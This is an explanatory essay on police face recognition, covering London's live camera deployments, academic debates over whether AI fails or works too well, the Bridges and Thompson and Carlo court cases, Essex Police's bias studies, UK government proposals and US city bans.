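The formula counts only harms, but the cameras also find wanted people. More than a quarter of the Metropolitan Police's 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. In Lewisham the cameras picked out a registered sex offender, and officers then found that he was using a browser that hid his search history, which a court had forbidden. He was jailed for 20 months. Police arrested another man at the Notting Hill Carnival almost ten years after a court first sought him for harassing a woman. They might well never have found him without the cameras, so arrests like his count most as a benefit.

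Big Brother Watch objects that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. The figures support this, since fewer than half of the 2,067 correct alerts led to an arrest. But the man in Lewisham was on the watchlist so that officers could check he was obeying the court, and an alert like that can be useful without an arrest.

Benefits may not grow in proportion to scanning. The example above assumed that twenty times as many scans would produce twenty times as many correct alerts. London has a limited number of wanted people, so to keep *t* constant the police would eventually have to add people wanted for less serious matters. There is no clear sign that this has started, since the Croydon pilot produced about one arrest for every 2,700 people who passed, slightly better than the force's overall rate of one for every 3,300.

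An average for *h* also hides how much the harm varies between false matches. Some end in a five-minute conversation, but officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents, and Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail. Six months is as long as about 50,000 five-minute stops, so a police force could halve its false matches and still do more harm if one of the remaining matches led to a case like hers. The total, *H*, also doesn't show who bears the harm. Eight of London's ten false alerts were for Black people, and *H* would be the same if the alerts had been spread evenly across racial groups.

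The hardest assumption to defend is that the total harm of scanning is the sum of the harms of each scan. The Court of Appeal in effect rejected the multiplication *N·s* when it held in *Bridges* that a negligible effect on each person gains no weight from the number of people affected. Critics of mass surveillance object instead that multiplying understates the harm. One camera on one street reveals that a person was there that afternoon. If cameras covered most of a city, operators who kept the results could reconstruct where that person went and whom they met, so each new camera would make the others more intrusive. The Metropolitan Police deletes the data of passers-by who trigger no alert, which prevents this for most people as long as the rule lasts.

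## Why do some critics say AI does not work and others that it works too well?

Critics of AI disagree about whether its errors are the main problem. Some say that many AI products do not do what their sellers claim, and that people should settle whether a product works before they argue about anything else. Others say that face recognition works well enough to be dangerous, and that complaints about its errors only help companies sell a better version. Both groups oppose much of the same police software, and several well-known critics have made both arguments.

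### The case that AI often does not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, object to what they call the functionality assumption, the habit of debating whether a system is fair or dangerous as though it worked. They started with a public database of more than 800 AI controversies, kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed and caused the harm, and sorted the failures into four kinds.

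| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | The data cannot reveal the answer, so no software could do the job | Software that claims to recognise criminals by their faces |
| Engineering failure | Developers design, build or test the system badly, or leave out a safeguard | Idaho's formula for limiting disability support, whose makers had to discard two-thirds of their records as faulty |
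| Failure after deployment | Conditions or users differ from those the developers planned for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable pictures in almost half of one year's face recognition searches |
| Communication failure | The seller overstates what the product can do | ScaleFactor, a start-up, sold AI bookkeeping while human accountants did most of the work |

Raji and colleagues want people to ask first whether a system works, because a working system may have benefits that justify some harm and a broken one does not. Michigan's fraud detection system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of cheating on unemployment benefits. One of them, Brian Russell, filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. One can object to that without deciding whether a state should automate fraud detection. It is also usually easier to measure whether a system works than whether it is fair,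 so sellers find it harder to dismiss the criticism that their product doesn't work.

Existing law helps too. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Buyers can sue under warranty, and people injured by a defective product can sue its maker even if they never bought it. Discrimination cases also get easier, because no one can defend a tool with unequal results unless it predicts something well.

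These remedies are weaker than they sound. Raji and colleagues concede that, as of 2022, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict in the United States. Warranty law compensates the purchaser, which for police software is the police department, not the person arrested. People can struggle to clear their names even when the evidence against them is shaky. After voice recognition software labelled more than half of 58,459 English language tests in Britain as invalid, the Home Office began cancelling visas without getting an expert opinion on the software. About 12,500 people appealed against immigration decisions and 3,600 won, but only some of them did so by disproving the cheating allegation.

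In *How to recognize AI snake oil*, the slides of a 2019 talk, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan predicted that face recognition would keep improving. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so software can learn the difference from enough labelled examples. Detecting hate speech is harder because reasonable people disagree about what counts as hate speech, and predicting how someone's life will turn out is harder still.

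His main evidence on prediction was a contest in which 457 researchers tried to forecast outcomes for children from about 13,000 pieces of information per family. The best entries did hardly better than a simple formula with four variables. He also cited a comparison between COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions. COMPAS used 137 pieces of information and was right about 65% of the time, while the formula was right about 67% of the time.

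Narayanan later expanded the talk into a book with Sayash Kapoor, *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They imagine three defendants with the same age, record and family history. One is deeply remorseful, the police arrested another by mistake, and the third intends to finish the job. A tool that sees only the shared facts has to give all three the same score. According to Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*, they say that predictive AI "will likely never work". But they call the progress of generative AI, which produces text and images, genuine and remarkable.

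The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna concede much less in *The AI Con* (2025). They describe a Senate forum at which Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their p(doom), the probability that AI will bring catastrophe, and got answers from 0 to 90%. They say that such numbers come from fantasy rather than data, and that they turn attention away from people like Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested after false face recognition matches. Yet some of the book's own examples are of software that works. Apps that turn a classmate's photograph into fake pornography hurt girls because they do what their makers promise.

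### Which of these claims still hold

The claims about impossible tasks have held up best. A better model still cannot detect a defendant's remorse if nobody has recorded it. The evidence on prediction is several years old, and models with much richer data might do somewhat better, but missing information is as much of an obstacle as weak software. As models improve, reliability objections stop applying to tasks like matching faces, where a right answer exists and the data contain it. But the objection to software that reads criminality from a face is as strong as it was in 2022.

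Claims about language models have held up much worse. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", partly because such fears assume the industry can get AI systems to carry out any clearly stated objective. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that reason for dismissing the fear is much weaker, though this doesn't mean people will lose control. According to Murray's *How to spot real value in AI*, Narayanan told an MIT audience that products in which an AI agent shops or navigates websites were "pretty much dead on arrival", but companies now sell such agents to the public.

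In the encyclopaedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) still argues that claims about the abilities of language models extrapolate from scores on finite sets of test questions, and lack support without a theory of how a model gets its answers. On her account, the model repeatedly outputs likely next words, and the people who test it mistake this for reasoning. That is a fair complaint about many benchmark results. But AI systems have now proved theorems that had been open for decades, with a computer checking the proofs, and no test set or training text could have contained the answers. Refusing to call this reasoning doesn't change what someone could do with the system.

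### The case that face recognition works too well

Hartzog and Selinger, in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), compare face recognition to the Trojan horse. People welcome the technology because it unlocks phones and sorts holiday photos, and they get used to it. Governments then have a tool of control they will find irresistible.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, want face recognition banned rather than regulated. In a piece on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), Hartzog says that the benefits people praise most would require surveillance everywhere. If so, the harm can't be removed without losing those benefits. In Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, Hartzog points out that faces, unlike fingerprints, are hard to hide and visible from far away, and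 that governments already hold names and faces together in driving licence records.

The argument fits a network of cameras that searches a whole city for fugitives. It fits less well when a detective searches custody photographs for one burglar, since that requires no new cameras. Hartzog still argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that only a ban will do, because mild uses make harsher ones seem normal. London offers some support, since the police there have moved from occasional deployments to cameras on lampposts. But the rule on deleting passers-by's data still stands, so mild uses do not automatically lead to harsher ones.

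*Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (Stark, 2019) builds on Hartzog and Selinger but compares face recognition to plutonium. Plutonium is dangerous but has a few specialised uses, such as powering space probes, and governments control it tightly. Stark thinks face recognition also has few legitimate uses and needs controls as strict as those on nuclear waste.

In *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Powles and Nissenbaum give three reasons to be wary of work that reduces bias in AI. First, bias has social causes that better data won't remove. Second, success can do harm, because software that learns to recognise Black women as well as it recognises white men exposes Black women to more surveillance. Third, focusing on bias draws attention away from whether the system should be built at all. A company that admits to bias and promises to fix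 it can present a relative improvement as a victory while its product spreads.

Ethicists at Santa Clara University replied that this is a false dilemma, because people can work on unfairness and on broader questions at the same time. Joy Buolamwini has done both. When the follow-up to her *Gender Shades* study showed that companies had improved, she warned that without justice, accuracy and technical fairness can produce tools that are "weaponized", as reported in MIT Technology Review's *Making face recognition less biased doesn’t make it less scary* (2019). Powles and Nissenbaum's argument is stronger when applied to governments. The Home Office responded to bias in the Police National Database's software by buying better software, which addressed the bias but left open how widely police should search.

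The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, tries to make a case against police use of face recognition that does not depend on the technology's accuracy. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) writes that face recognition is too dangerous for police "whether it is fully accurate or not" and should be banned.

### The industry's reply

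Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, argues in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (2022) that critics are describing software that no longer exists. He starts from a 2012 study in which the best commercial systems matched white people about 94.5% of the time and Black people 88.7%. By 2018 the best algorithms made errors on less than 0.2% of good photographs. At the US border, the error rate for women fell from 1.7% in 2017 to 0.2% in 2019. Baker blames the old gaps on too few training photographs of minorities and on bad lighting, both of which engineers can fix. He compares the remaining differences to those of a drug that works slightly better in men than in women, which doctors handle by adjusting the dose.

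The Security Industry Association, a trade body, gives more recent numbers in *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns*, updated in July 2026. Using NIST's June figures for mugshots, it reports that each of the top 100 algorithms recognised more than 99.5% of matching pairs for Black men, white men, Black women and white women. White men had the lowest score in 99 of the 100 algorithms.

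These results are good evidence against the claim that modern face recognition often fails to recognise Black people. But they concern false negatives, and wrongful arrests come from false positives. Baker is right that groups who are difficult to recognise are not obviously at more risk of false arrest. But NIST found in 2019 that the gaps in false positives between groups appeared even in good photographs, so better lighting would not have closed them.

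The association does look at 50 narrower groups, and says the top 100 algorithms are at least 97.2% accurate even for the group with the lowest accuracy, West African women aged 65 and over. It doesn't say what kind of errors make up the other 2.8%. If they are false matches, some of these algorithms would wrongly link about one pair of such women in 36, close to the one in 50 that the Federation of American Scientists found for the leading system in 2025. The association is right that some older differences came from bad data. Because of visa fraud in Somalia, NIST's files listed some people under several names, and NIST has since dropped the Somali records.

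Baker's main safeguard is to have an officer compare the two pictures, which he calls "stunningly easy" to arrange. But the detectives who arrested Kimberlee Williams did compare them, and thought she resembled the suspect. Guariglia cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found officers routinely ignore their own rules and arrest the most likely match without investigating first. Baker also assumes that the software reports only matches with a high score, but police often have it return the nearest faces whatever the score.

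Both sides also cite the same test to support opposite conclusions. In 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software falsely matched 28 members. The Security Industry Association calls the test skewed because the ACLU set the confidence level at 80%. Amazon later ran a similar test at 99% with 850,000 images and got no false matches. Raji and colleagues reply that 80% was the default setting, that Amazon's own promotional posts had used 80% or 85%, and that at least one police customer said it didn't know it should change the setting. Both accounts can be right, because the algorithm could be accurate enough while the product, as Amazon sold it, still failed in police use.

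In their replies, neither Baker nor the association says much about how the technology is used. Baker doesn't discuss a government that identifies protesters correctly. The association asks for "bounded, appropriate" uses, and its list of the technology's successes includes US border officials using it to identify more than 600,000 people who overstayed their visas. Someone who fears immigration agents having accurate software could cite the same figure as a reason for concern.

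### Criti-hype

Warnings about powerful AI can repeat the claims of the people who sell it. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech calls this criti-hype, which Raji and colleagues describe as criticism that both needs and feeds on hype. His example is researchers who warned that recommendation algorithms could control what people buy and how they vote, which the companies' own marketing also implied. The evidence suggests that the algorithms have little control over either. The personality scores of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that became notorious for manipulating voters, were barely better than chance.

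Besides giving technology free advertising, criti-hype can distract lawmakers. Those who worry about software that reads minds may overlook software that wrongly cuts off benefits. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which Vinsel complains that academics who denounce technology's harms tend to study fashionable inventions that few people yet use.

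But a warning can repeat the sellers' claims and still be true. The sellers of face recognition turned out to be largely right about how accurate it would become. When Hartzog and Selinger wrote in 2018, the evidence for their fears was thin in places, as London's unreliable early trials showed. Only a year later, Moscow police arrested Nikolay Glukhin. A warning that comes a little early may also be more useful than one that comes on time, because legislators take years to write rules.

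Some critics of surveillance object to the focus on exposing AI hype. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix argues that calling a tool hype is a technical claim that it cannot do what its promoters promise. He thinks this misses what matters about AI, which he sees as a series of political projects. Engineers can answer a technical claim by improving the tool, which leaves the critic without an objection. Legal claims that depend on a tool falling short of its advertising have the same limit. The officer in Evansville who searched for people on Clearview got roughly what the company advertises, so a claim for deception or breach of warranty would have failed.

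Critics who say AI does not work can fairly answer that people are losing benefits, homes and months of freedom to bad software today, and that a campaign that waits for a broader political settlement will not help them. A fraud detector that worked, or no detector at all, would have been enough to protect Michigan's 20,000 victims.

### Holding both positions at once

In 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton started an argument about AI sceptics with *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer. He divided opinion into people who think AI "is fake and sucks" and people who think it is real and dangerous, and sided with the second group. Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* tried to show how varied the sceptics are. Karpf argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that the technology is real but the hype is manufactured.

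Narayanan and Kapoor fit neither of Newton's camps. They say that predictive tools fail and that face recognition succeeds, and they worry about both. These claims are consistent because they concern different tasks. Their post *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) says that the book also covers AI that is "harmful even if it works well", such as face recognition for mass surveillance.

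The same system can also be too unreliable for one purpose and reliable enough for another. Suppose a government wants to find 200 organisers in a crowd of 10,000 protesters. Its software recognises 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of the other protesters.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 200 | 180 |
| Other protesters | 9,800 | 98 |

More than a third of the 278 people flagged are not organisers, so a court should not convict anyone on the software's results alone. But the software also found nine-tenths of the organisers, and a government that wants to frighten its opponents may not mind that it frightens 98 other people too. A critic can therefore be right that the software is too unreliable to use as evidence and also that it is effective for repression.

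The two claims conflict when they concern the same use in the same conditions. Big Brother Watch publicised that cameras at London stations had produced no correct matches, and it has also warned that live face recognition could make London feel like an open prison. If the cameras cannot recognise anybody, they cannot follow anybody. To be consistent, the campaign has to say either that it objects to the scanning itself or that the station cameras were poor and the Metropolitan Police's are good. Critics of autonomous weapons face the same choice between saying that the weapons will hit the wrong people and saying that no machine should choose whom to kill.

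Critics can also consistently say that the software makes mistakes and that they would oppose it even if it didn't. Guariglia, for example, calls the wrongful arrests "one more reason" for a ban that he wants regardless of accuracy. But the audience may remember only the mistakes. Hartzog and Selinger wrote in 2018 that some members of Congress, many of whom Amazon's software had recently misidentified, were "rightly worried". A member who worried only about being mistaken for a criminal could have relaxed when Amazon reported no false matches at the stricter setting, but Hartzog and Selinger would still have had just as much reason to want a ban.

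## What happened in the British courts as police face recognition was tested and improved?

Britain is a useful test case because one court ruled on objections to both the reliability of police face recognition and its use. In *Bridges*, the 2020 case about police cameras in Cardiff, the judges upheld one objection that better software could resolve and others that it could not. Over the next six years the police dealt with both kinds.

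Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained about two occasions when South Wales Police had probably scanned his face. In December 2017 he was a few feet from a police van on a busy shopping street, and he says he saw no sign about the cameras. The software checked passers-by against a list of 919 people that day and produced ten alerts, two of them wrong. In March 2018 he was protesting outside a defence exhibition. The cameras there produced one correct alert, for a woman who had made a false bomb report at the previous year's event. No officer spoke to Bridges on either day, so he could not complain of being stopped by mistake.

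A lower court rejected his claim in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three grounds out of five.

| Ground of appeal | Result | Would the objection survive perfect software? |
|---|---|---|
| Officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where | Succeeded | Yes |
| The force's data protection assessment was deficient | Succeeded | Yes |
| The force never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex | Succeeded | No, once a test had shown that it was perfect |
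| The scanning was out of proportion to its benefits | Failed | Yes |
| The force lacked an adequate policy document on sensitive data | Failed | Yes |

The first ground comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a government interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". This means under published rules clear enough that the outcome doesn't depend on the will of individual officials. South Wales Police could put suspects, wanted people and vulnerable people on a watchlist, but also "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges thought this could cover anyone the police were interested in. The force also had no rule about where the cameras could go. Perfectly accurate software would not have fixed this, and it would have helped an officer who chose targets arbitrarily to find them more reliably.

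The data protection ground followed from the first. The law requires a public body to assess the risks to people's rights before it processes their data in a risky way. The force's assessment had assumed that its use of the cameras respected the right to private life. The judges had ruled that it didn't, so the assessment was inadequate.

The equality ground comes closest to an objection about reliability. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must give proper thought to whether their policies might discriminate. Nobody proved that the Cardiff software was biased, and the manufacturer, NEC, would not release details of the photographs it had trained the software on. The force relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were wrong. He classed 98.5% of the people wrongly flagged as white north European and concluded that there was no bias. The judges replied that this showed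 little without knowing the ethnic mix of everyone who had walked past the cameras. To protect privacy, the force had deleted the data of everyone who triggered no alert, which made it impossible to check for bias on the street.

The force also argued that an officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it. The judges answered that people make mistakes about identity too, and that the force had a duty to find out about its software whatever its officers did afterwards. A force that bought flawless software and never tested it would still have broken that duty. To meet this objection, a police force needs evidence, and accurate software makes good evidence much easier to get.

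The proportionality ground was the broadest objection to the technology's use, and it failed because the judges gave no extra weight to the number of people scanned. But they noted that Bridges had complained only about what the police did to him on two particular days. They said that when someone challenges a general measure, such as a policy, it may well be right to weigh the effect on everyone it touches. That left room for a later claimant to challenge a whole policy and ask a court to consider the effect on everyone scanned.

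Bridges won a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The court did not ban the police from using the cameras, and it explained in some detail what had been missing.

### Testing the software

The Metropolitan Police got the evidence that South Wales had lacked by commissioning the National Physical Laboratory to test its software on footage from real deployments. In March 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant differences by race or sex at 0.6, the threshold the force was then using, either in how often the software recognised people on the list or in how often it flagged people who weren't. The judges in the next big case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), recorded that nobody in court disputed these findings.

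The force then made false alerts rarer by raising the threshold, first to 0.62 and then to 0.64 in July 2024. Between January and early September of that year, it had one false alert for every 33,435 faces. In the year to September 2025, it had about one for every 315,000. Some of that ninefold improvement probably came from the higher threshold rather than from better software.

The equality question could arise again, because the laboratory's finding covers one algorithm at particular settings and the Court of Appeal stressed that the duty to consider discrimination is ongoing. But a force with a recent test and a sensible threshold has a good answer to the objection that succeeded in 2020.

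### Rewriting the rules

Police could answer the discretion ground by drafting a better policy, but not by improving the software. In September 2024 the Metropolitan Police published a new policy that allows live face recognition in three situations.

The first situation is at a hotspot, an area 300 to 500 metres across. For a crime hotspot, either the crime rate or the rate at which crime is rising must be in the top quarter for that part of London. The police divide the city into a fixed grid of hexagons and score each one by the number of crimes there over three years, their seriousness and the number of days on which they occurred. There are also hotspots for missing people. The second situation is a security operation to protect critical infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence points to a threat. The force relied on this ground at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025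 and at Heathrow Airport that November. The third is when specific intelligence suggests that someone the police may lawfully seek is likely to be at a particular place.

Each situation has its own rules about who can go on the watchlist. At a crime hotspot, for example, the list can include people suspected of the kinds of crime common in that area, anyone suspected of a serious crime, anyone wanted by the courts, and certain offenders under supervision. A senior officer has to decide that each deployment is proportionate and must refuse it if a less intrusive method would work. Under London's policy, the more people a deployment affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate. The Court of Appeal had declined to take that number into account in Bridges's case.

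Big Brother Watch credits a lawsuit with some of these changes. Its director, Silkie Carlo, sued with Shaun Thompson in May 2024, three months after his false match. The force then told their lawyers that it was carrying out a thorough review, and conceded that parts of its old policy were unclear. But it had already decided on the review in March, so the lawsuit can't have been the only cause. The new policy also narrowed broad watchlist categories such as "victims" and people at "risk of harm", though the group says it removed them. Police can still put a victim of a serious crime on a list if they have specific intelligence about where the victim is and need to find them for an investigation or for their safety.

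### Thompson and Carlo

Thompson's own experience was a clear case of error. Police stopped him because the system falsely matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on their list, but still made him prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

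By the time the case reached a full hearing in January 2026, it no longer included that stop. The police had paid Thompson a settlement, and he and Carlo had dropped their challenge to the old policy. They now argued only that the new policy gave officers too much discretion, in breach of the rights to private life, free expression and peaceful assembly. They accepted that the police could lawfully use face recognition. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and they did not rely on the equality duty.

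That left the judges to decide whether the rules stopped officers from using the power on a whim. A broad power can be lawful, they explained, if its rules do this. The claimants' best point was that the rules did not always connect the people on a list with the place where the cameras stood. Someone who lived and committed crimes in south-west London could be on the list for a deployment in the north-east. Holgate and Farbey replied that suspects in hotspot crimes were connected to the place, because their alleged offences had to be of a kind that was common there. The police accepted that there was no such connection for serious offenders or people wanted by the courts. The judges thought other parts of the policy protected the public against arbitrary decisions about these groups, above all the rule that every deployment must be proportionate.

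The judges added that putting extra names on a list makes no difference to the rights of innocent passers-by. That is true of the scan itself, but not of the risk of a false match, which grows with the list. In the laboratory figures that the judgment quotes, a list ten times as long made a false alert ten times as likely. The objection to longer lists was therefore stronger than the judges allowed, but it concerns reliability, so it matters less as the software improves.

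The two sides also disagreed about how much of London the cameras could cover. Martin Utley, a mathematical modeller at University College London, estimated for the claimants that the policy allowed deployments in 85% of the force's area, or 62% counting only roads and paths. The police said that crime hotspots cover 25% of London, but that the parts of those hotspots where they could physically deploy cover only 7.6%. For the 7.6% figure, the police appear to have counted private homes, gardens and the Thames as part of London, though no camera van could go there, so the policy looks narrower than it would to someone walking around the city. The judges refused to admit Utley's evidence because, they said, the size of the area a policy covers does not determine whether its rules are clear or arbitrary. They were right on that question, but size would matter much more to whether the policy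 was proportionate, which nobody had asked them to decide.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which had joined the case, asked the judges to reconsider how intrusive face recognition is, which mattered because British courts demand more precise rules for more intrusive methods. The Commission cited mass surveillance, the harm done by errors and the deterrent effect on protest. The judges were not persuaded that the technology or anything else important had changed significantly since *Bridges*. This is fair for someone who walks past and triggers no alert, because the system still compares the face and then deletes the data. But the scale had become much larger. The South Wales watchlists held 400 to 800 people, and the force's contract capped them at 2,000, while London's lists averaged more than 15,000. Big Brother Watch counts 4.2 million faces scanned in London in 2025, while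 South Wales Police may have scanned about 500,000 in two years.

In April 2026 the judges dismissed the whole claim. William Page of Birmingham Law School, writing on the legal blog Inforrm, attributes this to how the claimants framed their case. Because they argued only about clarity, the court never decided whether the police needed to use the cameras as they did. It also did not decide whether the cameras went disproportionately to areas where ethnic minorities live, a complaint the judges said the claimants had only "faintly asserted". The claimants showed that the police had probably reused the same list in different places, since several lists were exactly the same length. The judges agreed this might have happened, but said it concerned how the police applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful. They also called it speculation to consider the effects of permanent cameras,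 although the police had already installed some in Croydon.

Page is right that the judgment leaves a lot open, but the claimants' choice is easy to understand. Their lead barrister had also represented Bridges, and had won on discretion and lost on proportionality, so arguing discretion again was the cautious option. It was also the ground that the police had worked on most since then. A challenge to the policy's proportionality would have been harder to win, but it might have made a court decide whether to count everyone scanned, which the Court of Appeal had left open.

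Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. There was no public sign of a ruling on it by early December 2026.

Objections that don't concern reliability can therefore lose their force too. The objection to police discretion, which was not about errors, won in the Court of Appeal, but six years later it failed against a policy that allowed far more scanning. An objection to how the technology is used can fail this way when it attacks a lack of rules, because the authorities can write some. New rules would not answer an objection to any scanning of crowds, but British judges have shown little sympathy for that one.

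### Why did Essex Police treat better recognition as bias?

Essex Police had used live face recognition since August 2024 and made more than 120 arrests with it. The force then asked University of Cambridge researchers to test its system. Wilding and Booth described the unexpected result in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* (2026). The researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. The cameras recognised about half of those on the watchlist and very rarely flagged anyone else. But they were significantly better at recognising Black people than people from other ethnic groups, and better at recognising men than women.

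Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, explained that a wanted person who walks past the cameras is more likely to be caught if they are Black. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people are wanted for the same crimes, and that the cameras recognise 60 of the Black suspects and 45 of the white ones. Nobody has been falsely accused, but the police catch a third more Black suspects than white ones. The unfairness comes from the false negatives, because a miss benefits the wanted person and the software would miss more of the white suspects.

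Whether being easy to recognise harms someone depends on why the police are looking for them. Essex watchlists also include missing people and people at risk of harm. If the same software finds missing Black teenagers more often than missing white ones, the white teenagers are worse off.

This is still an objection about reliability, because software that never missed anyone would recognise both groups equally. It shows that an error rate can be unfair to the people the software correctly recognises. Even with perfect software, the choice of who goes on the watchlist could be unfair. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the force's account of the episode, says that the force doesn't routinely record the ethnic make-up of its lists. Without that record, nobody can say whether the lists include a disproportionate share of one group.

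The force stopped its deployments, asked the supplier to improve the software and waited for a second study, which arrived three months after the first. In this one, the National Physical Laboratory reused the footage from its earlier tests for London and South Wales. It also found that the software recognised Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference was not statistically significant. At thresholds of 55, 60 and 65 it found no significant bias in correct or false matches. (The supplier uses a different scale from London's, so 55 here can't be compared with 0.64 there.)

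The two studies disagree less than the headlines suggest, because both point in the same direction and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The force's claim that neither study found the software disproportionately misidentifying people is more reassuring than the evidence supports. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in Chelmsford were Black, though only a quarter of the actors were, and that the Cambridge researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain it. If the errors had fallen at random, four or more of the six would have been Black about one time in 27. With only six errors, this is weak evidence of bias, but it doesn't show that the software is fair.

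A lower threshold can narrow the gap between groups, but it also flags more innocent people. Paul Taylor, the chief scientific adviser to the police, advised the force not to go below 50 without an exceptional reason. He also saw no case for going above 55, because the cameras would miss a larger number of dangerous offenders. A setting of 51 would have raised identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%, and he thought the change was not necessarily justified. The force chose 55 and decided it could start using the cameras again.

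Essex Police says that its past deployments showed no disparity in alerts, stops or arrests, and that it will keep checking. The force commissioned tests and changed its practice in response to a bad result, which is roughly what the Court of Appeal had told police forces to do in 2020. Those steps also led it to resume using the cameras, with the support of two academic studies.

### The government's plans

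In November 2026 the government announced that it would put police use of face recognition on a clearer legal footing. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), an independent watchdog will oversee police use and advise ministers on new technologies. In extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using them. The police will have to use software that has been independently tested for bias by age, sex and race. A specific law will require face recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence, and the government will write a code of practice for the police and another for private businesses such as shops. The announcement did not name a bill or give a timetable.

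Bias testing deals with errors, but most of the plan's other measures deal with how police use the technology. The Home Office says that forces will be able to adopt a replacement for the Police National Database's biased algorithm from 2027. It is also paying £11 million to triple the number of vans with live face recognition cameras, so scanning will probably grow under the new rules.

In one of the announcement's success stories, police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking the conditions they lived under. The police may well have been right to check all 86, given what those offenders had done. But the other 79 were apparently identified correctly and breaking no rule that day, so neither rules on accuracy nor more accurate software would have prevented those stops.

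How much the new law restrains the police will depend on its wording. In the first round of his case, Bridges's lawyers asked for a rule that police could use the cameras only where there was reasonable suspicion or a real probability that the people they sought would be there. Neither court thought such a rule necessary. The government now proposes a similar but weaker rule, that officers must believe wanted people "could be present in an area". With 15,000 names on a list, that will be true of almost any busy street in London.

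If Parliament passes a law like this, it will be even harder to argue that the police lack clear rules. Someone who objects to the scanning itself would then have to rely mainly on proportionality, the ground on which Bridges lost.

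## Have bans and company moratoria outlasted the inaccuracy that helped prompt them?

Several of the best-known American limits on police face recognition date from 2019 and 2020, when concern about errors peaked. Most are still in place, though some have serious gaps. Lawmakers who loosened bans mainly cited the need to solve crimes, and better accuracy was at most a supporting reason.

### San Francisco and Boston

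In 2019 San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition. The ordinance, the Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), requires departments to seek the board's approval for other surveillance tools, such as licence plate readers, but gives them no way to get approval for face recognition.

Only one of the ordinance's seven findings mentions face recognition. In it, the supervisors declared that the danger to civil rights and liberties "substantially outweighs its purported benefits", and that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring. None of the findings mentions errors. The supervisors might have counted false arrests as part of the racial injustice, but police could also add to it with software that made no errors, by using it mostly on Black residents. The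 reasons given in public were more mixed. Aaron Peskin, the ordinance's lead sponsor, argued that the software was "not ready for prime time", an objection to its reliability that does not appear in the ordinance's text.

One of the three recitals in Boston City Council's *Ordinance Banning Facial Recognition Technology in Boston* (2020) is that the technology is less accurate for African American and Asian American faces, and that this bias could harm people who already face more surveillance and harassment. The other two concern governments' use of surveillance during the pandemic and the bans that nearby towns had already passed. Ricardo Arroyo, who sponsored the ordinance, told GBH (2020), a local broadcaster, that the technology had an obvious racial bias and could chill protest. His co-sponsor, Michelle Wu, pointed to the wrongful arrest in Michigan. The police commissioner, William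 Gross, objected only to the errors. "Until this technology is 100%, I'm not interested in it," he said, according to My TechDecisions.

The two bans' different reasons have had little effect on how they work, because neither contains a clause that ends it when the software reaches some level of accuracy. Boston's recital about accuracy is weaker now than in 2020, at least for the best algorithms, but the ban appears to remain in force. Even when a recital is out of date, the law stands until the council makes the effort to repeal it.

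Both bans have remained in place, but enforcing them has been harder. Boston lets its police use evidence about a specific crime even if someone else's face recognition system may have produced it. San Francisco's rule is stricter and forbids departments to use any information from face recognition unless they received it without asking. But police there and in Austin, Texas, got other agencies to run searches for them, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025). If the San Francisco officers asked for those searches, they seem to have broken the ban rather than found a loophole.

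### IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

Three large companies withdrew from police face recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd.

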